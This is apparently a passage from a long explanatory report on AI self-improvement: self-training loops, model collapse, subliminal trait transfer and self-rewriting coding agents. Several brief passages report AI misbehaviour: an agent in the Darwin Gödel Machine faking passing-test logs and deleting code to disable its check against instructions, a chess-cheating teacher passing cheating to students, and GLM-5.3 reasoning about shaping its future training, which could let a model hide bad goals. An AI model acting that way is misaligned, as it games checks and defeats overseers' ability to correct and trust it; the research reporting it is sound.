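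The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the comparison assumes that GPT-4o is always right, and GPT-4o probably also makes more mistakes on harder questions. Bad labels can't fully explain the plateau, because the model with four billion weights kept improving through the third round while its labels were getting worse.

### SEAL

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes the data for its own fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task or body of knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues compare the model to a student who rewrites lecture material as notes before an exam.

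In the main experiment, the model reads a short passage and writes a list, called a self-edit, of things that follow from it. A training program uses the self-edit to make a small update to the model, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its score measures how useful the self-edit was.

An outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five, and the software tests them all and keeps the best. The training program then trains the model to write self-edits more like the ones the software kept.

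The starting model was Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights. Zweiger and colleagues tested it on passages and questions from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension dataset:

| Training data | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| Passage and self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| Passage and similar notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model | 46.3% |
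| Self-edits after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0% |

Further rounds brought smaller gains. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model had quickly settled on a style that breaks a passage into simple facts.

The researchers also tried SEAL on visual puzzles. The model chose from a human-made menu of ways to transform the example puzzles and set a few training options, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent before the outer loop and 100 per cent for the best human-designed settings. This evidence is weaker because the researchers used only eight test puzzles and picked ones that the model could solve with the right settings.

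When a model using SEAL updated itself on one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell. The method is also slow, because testing each self-edit requires fine-tuning and evaluating a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

### What the models did not make

| | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps the model catalyses | Writing tasks and solutions | Writing questions and answers, and labelling by vote | Writing self-edits and choosing some training settings |
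| Verifier | Python | The Solver's majority vote | Questions or puzzles with known answers |
| Base or starting model | Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 or OctoThinker, which derives from Llama | Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.2 |
| Other outside inputs | Task types, prompts, one seed program, training code, compute | Choice of mathematics, prompts, filtering rules, training code, compute | Passages, puzzles, prompts, menu of tools, training code, compute |
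| Useful rounds | Not divided into rounds | One to three | About two |

All three models catalyse reaction 4, the writing of raw data. R-Zero's model also catalyses reaction 6, since the Solver's votes determine which questions stay and what their labels are. None of the models catalyses reaction 2, because people wrote the training software and fixed how it changes the weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, points out that a self-edit could be any program that changes the system. But both studies limited self-edits to training data and settings.

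The most important outside input is the starting model. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, "zero data" means only that people supply no questions or answers at this stage of training. The base models had already learned from a vast amount of human text how to write Python programs and mathematics questions.

The three systems also differ from the pipeline's reaction 7, which makes a model out of human text and checked data. Each system adjusts a model that somebody else has made, and none can build one from scratch. In chemical terms, this is closer to modifying a molecule than to assembling a new one.

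Newer systems extend the method to other tasks, often by adding more outside software. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses no human-written questions when it trains a model to search for information, but it relies on an external search environment. *Agent0* trains two copies of a base model together and gives them tools. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains a model to reason about images. One copy proposes a picture and a question, a second writes code that draws the picture, and a third answers the question.

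### Do the gains level off?

The gains from self-training usually level off in small models, often after about three rounds. *Tool-R0* (2026) trained models to use software tools for five rounds, and the smaller models typically peaked around the third. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) ran a different method for six rounds on a Qwen3 model with four billion weights, and the scores flattened after the third. The paper attributes this to the method being a form of imitation, which limits how much the model can improve.

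Larger models tend to keep improving for longer. The larger model in the *Tool-R0* experiment was still improving after five rounds, and R-Zero and Absolute Zero show a similar pattern. Self-training may also hardly work below a minimum level of ability. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained models on logic puzzles without the answers. A model with one billion weights went from 7.8 to 8.4 per cent correct, while one with four billion improved by 31 per cent relative to its starting score. The paper suggests that a model must solve about 30 per cent of the puzzles before its own judgements provide more signal than noise. Three rounds is therefore a poor guide to how long self-training would help a much larger model.

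*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reviews some of the explanations for the plateau, and more than one may be right. In one account, the model that writes the problems learns to game its reward. Another study found that first-attempt accuracy rose while the variety of outputs and performance on unfamiliar tasks declined.

Repetition is the explanation for R-Zero's decline with the clearest experimental support. R-Zero penalises similar questions only within a batch, so the Challenger can reuse old questions in later rounds or test the same skill in different words. *R-Diverse* (2026) penalises both. With these penalties, a Qwen3 model with four billion weights improved in each of five rounds and reached 52.6 on mathematics. In the same comparison, R-Zero peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, which is about what Huang and colleagues' model scored before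 training. R-Diverse used no outside documents, so at least part of R-Zero's decline was avoidable without them. Five rounds are too few to show whether the improvement would have lasted.

SPICE is the most direct test of whether outside documents help. It resembles R-Zero, but the Challenger draws each question and its correct answer from a passage in a collection of 20,000 documents, so the label comes from a document instead of a vote. The same model then has to answer the question without seeing the passage. The reward for a question is highest when half of the attempts to answer it succeed.

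Liu and colleagues compared several methods on the same Qwen3 base model with four billion weights. The scores are averages over mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, so they are not comparable with R-Zero's mathematics scores above:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 35.8 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 |
| Questions from a fixed model with 32 billion weights | 43.0 |
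| SPICE | 44.9 |

SPICE did better than a method that used a model eight times as large to write the questions. In a separate comparison, SPICE scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Mathematical documents helped most on mathematics, and general ones helped most on general reasoning.

However, when Liu and colleagues kept the documents but rewarded the Challenger with Absolute Zero's formula, which favours harder questions, the score was only 40.7, the same as SPICE scored without documents. Choosing questions of the right difficulty therefore seems to matter about as much as having documents.

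SPICE also doesn't show that documents prevent a plateau. The model improved steadily during training, but the run ended after 640 steps. The software drew 128 documents at each step, so on average it used each document about four times. A longer run would have to keep reusing the same documents or add new ones.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that self-training stalls when each new batch of data, however large, contains nothing more for the model to learn. This explanation fits both R-Diverse and SPICE. The researchers propose three remedies: bringing in outside information, exploiting differences in ability between the roles the model plays, and giving the model more weights and computing time as the data become richer. On this view, documents are one of several useful sources of new material.

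Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that most self-improvement loops level off quickly without outside feedback, and that even the most sophisticated ones depend on benchmarks and criteria made by people. R-Diverse is a partial exception, since its training continued to help for five rounds with no outside answers, but people designed the penalties that made this possible.

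Reliable checks don't guarantee steady progress either. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment on code in which the reward was verifiable, yet the model's success rate rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes almost to zero. They conclude that loops with no outside input degrade, but that nobody has established how little outside input is enough to prevent this.

### Synthetic data in frontier models

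Data written by models is called synthetic data. Chen and colleagues describe training on self-generated data as the closest thing the field has to an industrial standard. But they warn that outsiders can see only what leading developers publish about their practices, so much of the most advanced work is hidden.

Some of the research on small models comes from large companies. Researchers at Tencent led the work on R-Zero, and SPICE came from Meta. The largest models trained in the two projects have eight billion weights, so the results show that the companies are studying self-training, but not how much they use it to train their most capable models.

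Developers have a strong reason to use synthetic data, since human text is limited. Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that by 2028 developers will be training frontier models on all public human-written text, and expect further progress to depend on models that can generate their own useful training data.

Developers can also combine human and synthetic data. Huang and colleagues found that training on human-labelled problems worked better after R-Zero than on its own, by up to 2.35 points for the Qwen3 model with four billion weights. Self-generated data may therefore be useful for training a frontier model even if a loop using only that data would stall after a few rounds.

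## What is lost and what is inherited when models train on model output

R-Zero, SPICE and similar systems filter a model's output before training on it. Without a filter, each model learns from a random sample of what the previous one wrote, and anything too rare to appear in the sample disappears. Over several generations, the models lose diversity and accuracy, a decline researchers call model collapse. Model output can also pass on traits that aren't in the text, such as preferences and skills.

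### A worked case

The simplest example uses numbers instead of language. Suppose that a population of numbers follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². We draw *n* numbers from it and fit a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The best choice of mean is the sample average *x̄*, and the best choice of variance is the average squared distance from it:

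*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

We then draw *n* new numbers from the fitted curve, throw the old ones away, fit again and repeat.

The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because a sample lies closer to its own average, *x̄*, than to the true mean, μ. The average squared distance from μ has an expected value of σ². The average squared distance from *x̄* is smaller by (*x̄* − μ)², which has an expected value of σ²/*n*. So the expected variance after one round is σ²(1 − 1/*n*), and every later round multiplies it by the same factor. With *n* = 100, each round removes 1 per cent of the expected variance, and about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains after 100 rounds.

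Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that even with this correction, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 if the sample size is fixed. The average stays constant because the variance grows very large in a few runs while shrinking in nearly all the others. The uncorrected version is skewed in the same way. After 100 rounds, an average of 37 per cent of the variance is left, but the median run has only about 13 per cent.

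Words can vanish in the same way. If a word makes up one in 1,000 of the words a model writes, a sample of 1,000 words has a better than one-in-three chance of missing it. If the sample misses it, a successor that copied the sample's word frequencies would never write the word, and neither would any later model trained the same way. Repeating this process would eventually leave only one word.

A real language model generalises from its sample instead of copying its frequencies, which can help or hurt. Shumailov and colleagues describe two further sources of error. A model may be unable to represent the data, as when we fit a single bell curve to a population with two peaks. The training procedure may also favour some solutions over others, however much data there is.

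### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block in the collection (tokens are words or word fragments), which produced an artificial collection as large as the original. The researchers fine-tuned the next model on this artificial collection, used that model to write another, and continued to the ninth generation.

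The damage was measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better. Perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28 when later generations trained without any of the original data, but performance fell only slightly when every generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of it.

The text also got much stranger. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with confused remarks about architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To test whether the models' tendency to repeat phrases was to blame, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition, but perplexity doubled.

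The experiment was a severe test because its main condition discarded all the real text after the first round. The models also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so rare phrasing was scarce in the artificial text from the start.

### Keeping the old data

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) changed one assumption by training each new model on the original data and all the synthetic data so far. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) reports that in this and several similar studies the error stayed within a fixed limit. It also cites a result by Apratim Dey and David Donoho that, for a wide range of models, this limit is π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error.

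We can see where π²/6 comes from by following the fitted mean in the worked case and, for simplicity, treating the variance as known. If we discard the old numbers, each round adds a new error with variance σ²/*n*, so after *t* rounds the total is *t*σ²/*n*, which grows without limit. If we keep everything, the fit in round *t* averages *t* batches, and the newest batch moves the mean by only 1/*t* of its own error. The total is then

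(σ²/*n*)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²),

and the sum in brackets approaches π²/6.

The variance hardly shrinks either. In round *t* it is multiplied by an expected factor of 1 − 1/(*nt*²), which soon becomes almost exactly 1. The table compares three ways of running the worked case, all starting with 100 real numbers.

| Data used for each later fit | Expected variance after 100 rounds | Eventual expected variance |
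|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers from the last fit | 37% | 0% |
| 90 numbers from the last fit and 10 new real ones | 95% | 95% |
| All numbers so far, with 100 synthetic ones added each round | 98% | 98% |

In the last row, 99 per cent of the data are synthetic by the hundredth round, yet almost no variance is lost. We can therefore infer little from the percentage of synthetic data unless we also know what happened to the old data.

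Models can converge on reality even as the share of real data falls towards zero, provided it falls slowly enough. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) analyses a simple training loop in which each round mixes a share α of real data with the previous model's output. Ignoring sampling error, each round multiplies the gap between the model and reality by 1 − α. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap after *t* rounds is 1/(*t* + 1) of its original size, so it shrinks towards zero. But if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size.

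Keeping old data is also closer to what developers do. Vu and colleagues examined published descriptions of the training data for the Llama, GPT and Microsoft Phi model families and found that developers reuse old datasets and add new material. They think the most realistic description is that developers accumulate data but train on a sample of it, because compute is limited. The evidence comes mostly from older models, because developers have published much less about their training data since 2023. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* goes further and dismisses the collapse results as irrelevant to real training, because no developer throws away all the real data and trains only on randomly sampled output.

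### Why the results disagree

Some recent work is still pessimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and recovery as nearly impossible. It adds that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that larger models are more vulnerable. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving. By contrast, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) surveys studies, some of which found that mixing real and synthetic data avoided collapse completely or even helped.

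Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse in different ways, as *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error keeps growing from one generation to the next, while the proof of strong collapse concerns whether the error keeps falling as a developer adds more data. A model could pass the first test and fail the second if it never deteriorates badly but also never gets as good as more real data would have made it. That would still be a problem for a developer counting on synthetic data to replace human text.

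The other big difference is whether anyone selects the data. Most of the theory assumes that models train on random samples of output, whereas developers try to keep the good ones. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites a finding that if a reward model (a model that scores outputs) chooses the training data, repeated retraining optimises for the reward model's preferences. The outputs then change in a particular direction instead of drifting at random.

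Selection also reduces variety, as the bell curve illustrates. Suppose that larger numbers are better, and in each round we draw a very large sample, keep the larger half and fit a new curve to it. The mean rises by 0.80 standard deviations in the first round, but the variance falls to 36 per cent of its original value. With less variation to select from, the second round adds only 0.48 of the original standard deviations, and the third adds 0.29. The total gain never exceeds about two standard deviations. Filtering therefore improves the average but reduces variety much faster than random sampling does, and the gains level off, much as they did in the small self-training experiments. Further gains in this example would require new variation from another source.

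Selection also helps only if the filter picks out the better outputs. Zenil and colleagues point out that a model trained to reproduce its predecessor's output perfectly would be the same model, so improvement needs some other standard. If one family of models both generates and scores the outputs, rising scores may only mean that the models increasingly agree with one another.

Other developers' models are one possible source of new material. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI writes up to 40 per cent of the content on popular sites such as Quora, so a developer who collects text from the internet will collect output from many models. Each of those models may have been trained on private data that was not used to train the others. Vu and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments on language models, that models can learn from one another's private data through this output but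 also risk becoming more alike. In their mathematical model, a developer's first estimates can be biased because its data are incomplete, and training on the output of other developers' models can remove the bias.

An old model's output can remain available after its training data has been deleted. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* gives the example of GPT-3. OpenAI says it has deleted the model's original training datasets, so GPT-3's output may reflect books that OpenAI can no longer use to train a new model.

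### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe and repeat the basic experiment:

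1. Instruct a model to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Remove any answer that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

After training, the student names owls more often, although it was trained only on numbers. A control student, trained on numbers from a model with no special instruction, doesn't change this way. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the trait was misalignment (harmful or unintended behaviour) instead of a favourite animal. The preference for owls did not pass between different base models, for example from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

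*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a simple explanation of why a shared starting point would help. Write the original weights as θ₀ and the teacher's weights as θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction in which the teacher has moved and ε is how far. Training on the teacher's output changes the student's weights by some small amount δ. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

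|δ|² − 2ε(δ · Δ).

If δ points even slightly in the direction of Δ, then δ · Δ is positive. For a small enough step, the second term outweighs the first and the student moves closer to the teacher. The love of owls is part of the difference between the teacher and the original model, so the student can pick up some of it by training on the numbers.

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's output pushes a student with the same initial weights toward the teacher. If the two models started with different weights, there is no reason to expect a given weight to have the same function in both, so the proof doesn't hold.

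Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that skills can pass through unrelated data too. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests from a set that excluded any involving spelling or counting letters. Training a student on these answers raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, compared with the teacher's 95.2 per cent.

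In another experiment, they trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists replied in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and to none of those with men's names. Another teacher cheated at a computer chess task. A student trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

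### How general the effect is

The replications confirm the effect, but its strength varies widely. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a large effect in a Qwen model, a smaller one in Google's Gemma and almost none in Mistral's Ministral. When the trait was a preference for Donald Trump, the Qwen student named Trump in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for its control. But some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher was meant to prefer.

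A teacher model's preference for pandas is hard to see in the number lists it generates. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell those lists from ordinary ones, it did barely better than chance.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from a particular training method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They found that the effect was strongest when this set was of medium size, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. One student learned a preference for wolves while its system prompt called it ChatGPT. It named wolves in 98 per cent of its answers under that prompt, but in only 1 per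 cent under the model's default prompt.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found an exception to the claim about LoRA. When they trained all 160 million weights of Pythia-160M, a small model, the preference still passed to the student. They also found transfer between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures, so a shared base model isn't strictly necessary.

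Starting from the same model does make a big difference in those experiments, though. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of the students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among these was 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19 per cent of the students beat every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The gap was much less consistent when the student learned from the teacher's full list of next-word probabilities instead of from sampled text. Developers often use these probabilities to train smaller models.

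Researchers also disagree about where the signal is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, which suggests that it lies in the exact sequence. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies. This kept between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models, and between 5 and 36 per cent in OLMo models. The signal's location may differ from one model to another.

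A self-training loop that repeatedly fine-tunes one base model on its own output is close to the best case for this kind of inheritance, because teacher and student start from the same weights. A successor that a developer pretrains from scratch has new initial weights, so traits should usually pass to it less easily. Better defences may also limit the transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new tasks it tested, but also presents a method that identified and blocked the transfer without reducing task performance.

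Ordinary screening of the data may miss other problems. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Models that reason about future models

A model could also influence its successors by considering what its actions will teach them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes signs of this in tests by the safety organisation Apollo Research. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, that developers might train on its output and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It then took this into account when deciding what to do.

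In these examples, the model appeared to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that the same reasoning could help a model preserve bad goals by behaving well in training, so that training doesn't change them. Their best guess is that this reasoning came from reinforcement learning, in which models can learn to reason about how training will score them.

### Quality and the RAF conditions

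The seven-reaction pipeline keeps human text among its training data. But the RAF conditions don't account for quantities, so a pipeline with 0.1 per cent human text and one with 90 per cent count as the same network, even though the first may be far more likely to collapse.

The RAF conditions also do not depend on how well the verifier works. If the judge in reaction 6 approves everything, the reaction still has its catalyst, so all seven reactions remain in the maximal RAF even if each model writes less varied and less accurate text than the one before. The result changes only if a model loses an ability that its label requires, and inherited traits rarely have that effect. For example, a model that cheats at chess can still write software and generate data.

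## Models that write training code and run experiments

In Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SEAL, models wrote training data, but people wrote the training software. Writing that software is reaction 2 in the seven-reaction pipeline, where its catalyst is "people or a model". Including models as a catalyst now has strong support, since they write most of the code at one leading developer. Reaction 1 is drawing up a research plan, and its only listed catalyst is people. Models have begun to choose experiments, which is part of reaction 1, but people still set the goals.

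### Propose, run, score, keep

Most systems that use a model to improve software repeat four steps:

1. Propose. The model reads a program and its past results, then writes a change.
2. Run. Software runs the changed program.
3. Score. An evaluator, which is a verifier that returns a number, measures the result.
4. Keep. If the score is good enough, the software saves the new version for the model to build on.

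Weco's *Overview* describes a commercial version. The customer supplies code and a script that prints a number, such as a speedup of 2.5. Weco's software then explores a tree of variants, running and measuring each one before building on the best.

The cycle suits AI research because computers can measure much of what researchers want, such as how fast a training program runs or how well the resulting model does on a test. The improvements build up in the program, and none of the four steps changes the weights of the model that proposes the changes.

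A search that keeps only improvements can get stuck. Suppose two changes together would make a program twice as fast, but either one alone would slow it down. The search discards whichever change it tries first and never finds the combination. Many systems therefore keep a varied collection of programs, including some that are not the best so far.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary system that keeps a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better programs to produce new candidates, which are scored by an evaluator that the user typically supplies. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions preserving variety by evolving several separate populations or by keeping the best program of each kind, such as the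 best short one and the best long one.

Novikov and colleagues (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide compute. It also sped up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, by 23 per cent. Google uses that kernel to train its Gemini models, and the speedup cut their training time by 1 per cent.

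These two figures imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 per cent. To make training much faster, a system would have to improve many such parts.

The Gemini models inside AlphaEvolve did not change while it ran. But Google used the faster kernel to train later Gemini models, so a model helped write software that helped make its successors. This is a real example of the first loop in the seven-reaction pipeline, although the model improved only a small part of the software.

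Before the cycle starts, people write a description of the problem, a simple starting program and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months refining their goals because they discovered some of the constraints only when they saw the program's early attempts.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program its user supplies, while some other systems work on their own code. That idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

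Their system improves a coding agent, a language model connected to software that lets it read, write and run code over many steps. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

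The agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent in 80 iterations on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in public software projects. It rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. The changes were mostly practical, such as viewing part of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

The underlying model stayed fixed throughout. Zhang and colleagues also put different models into the first agent and the best agent from the SWE-bench run, with these results on SWE-bench:

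| Model inside the agent | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The improvements were therefore in the software around the model, and they carried over to a newer model. But the gain depended heavily on which model used the software.

In one comparison, the first agent made all the changes and progress soon slowed, which suggests that better agents were also better at improving agents. In another, the system kept only the latest agent, and progress suffered because one bad change held back every agent after it. The best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

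The design assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a later method by Lai and colleagues that aims to measure this more directly, by choosing agents based on how well their descendants perform. The scores may also overstate the agents' ability, since METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing SWE-bench solutions written by recent agents.

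In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce a fault in which agents falsely reported using a tool, for example by writing a fake log of passing tests. The checking software relied on special markers in the agent's messages to detect this. One agent disabled the check by removing the code that produced the markers, although its instructions told it not to, and earned a perfect score without fixing the fault.

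### AIDE²

Weco's AIDE², released in July 2026, has two nested cycles. In the inner cycle, a research agent called AIDE improves machine-learning programs. In the outer cycle, the system rewrites AIDE itself. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that after eight days the rewritten agent did better than the version Weco's experts had tuned by hand for two years.

AIDE² has two safeguards against misleading scores. It keeps a rewrite only if the new agent does well on a hidden evaluation, as *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* explains, so an agent can't pass just by fitting the tests it has seen. AI Engineer's profile of Weco adds that the system compares agents under fixed evaluation budgets. A new version therefore can't win just by running more experiments.

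Weco called the result the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works. That is hard to accept if the term covers any agent that improves its own code, because the Darwin Gödel Machine did that a year earlier. If the term means a model that builds a better model, AIDE² doesn't qualify, because it rewrites the agent's software without retraining the language model inside it.

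In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier self-improving agents, with less computing time spent on the search. They developed their agent with a small model, GPT-5 mini, then tested it with the larger GPT-5. On a version of SWE-bench, it matched the best officially checked agents designed by people.

Zhang and colleagues note that an agent could in principle rewrite its own training program and produce a new model, but they left this for later because training takes so much compute. The best evidence on that kind of work comes from the companies that train the largest models.

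### How much of the code models write

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published the most detailed figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that the company was adding to its main codebase, up from the low single digits in early 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90 per cent or more, but their estimate also counts scripts and experimental code.

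The share of code a model writes is a poor measure of its share of the work, because an engineer may spend an hour deciding what a program should do and the model a minute writing it. Engineers at Anthropic still direct and review most of what Claude writes.

A typical Anthropic engineer also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

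The benefit of eight times as much code depends on how much of a researcher's job was coding. In a simple economic model where researchers always spend the same share of their time on code, it multiplies their output by 8 to the power of that share. Output would double if coding took a third of their time, and rise to 2.8 times its previous level if coding took half.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, tried several standard models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

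Survey estimates of how much AI raises researchers' productivity vary widely. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with its best model compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median estimate was that AI made respondents three times as fast, but they estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The difference may arise partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

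Some of that extra work is still useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without Claude, the company would probably have left much of this work undone.

### Running experiments

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run faster while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

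The test doesn't show that Anthropic can train its large models 52 times as fast. The possible speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and developers have already put great effort into the programs that train frontier models. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started with the same code.

Outside tests show a similar improvement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. They also measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. On METR's largely software tasks, this horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

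In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI examined research tasks that its own researchers had handed to its agents. It estimated that the agents had completed, without further help, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

The judge is itself a Claude model, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can shift the success rate in the short term. The rate also depends on which tasks people delegate. If researchers learn to avoid the agents' weak areas, it rises even if the agents don't improve. It understates improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents get better.

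### Choosing experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to study how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

The agents were scored on the share of a performance gap that they recovered. The gap runs from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, for example, training the strong model to score 70 would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in about a week, while the agents recovered 97 per cent.

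The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, so the comparison was not between equal efforts. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. The method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

Anthropic also found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had made a wrong decision, showed different Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time.

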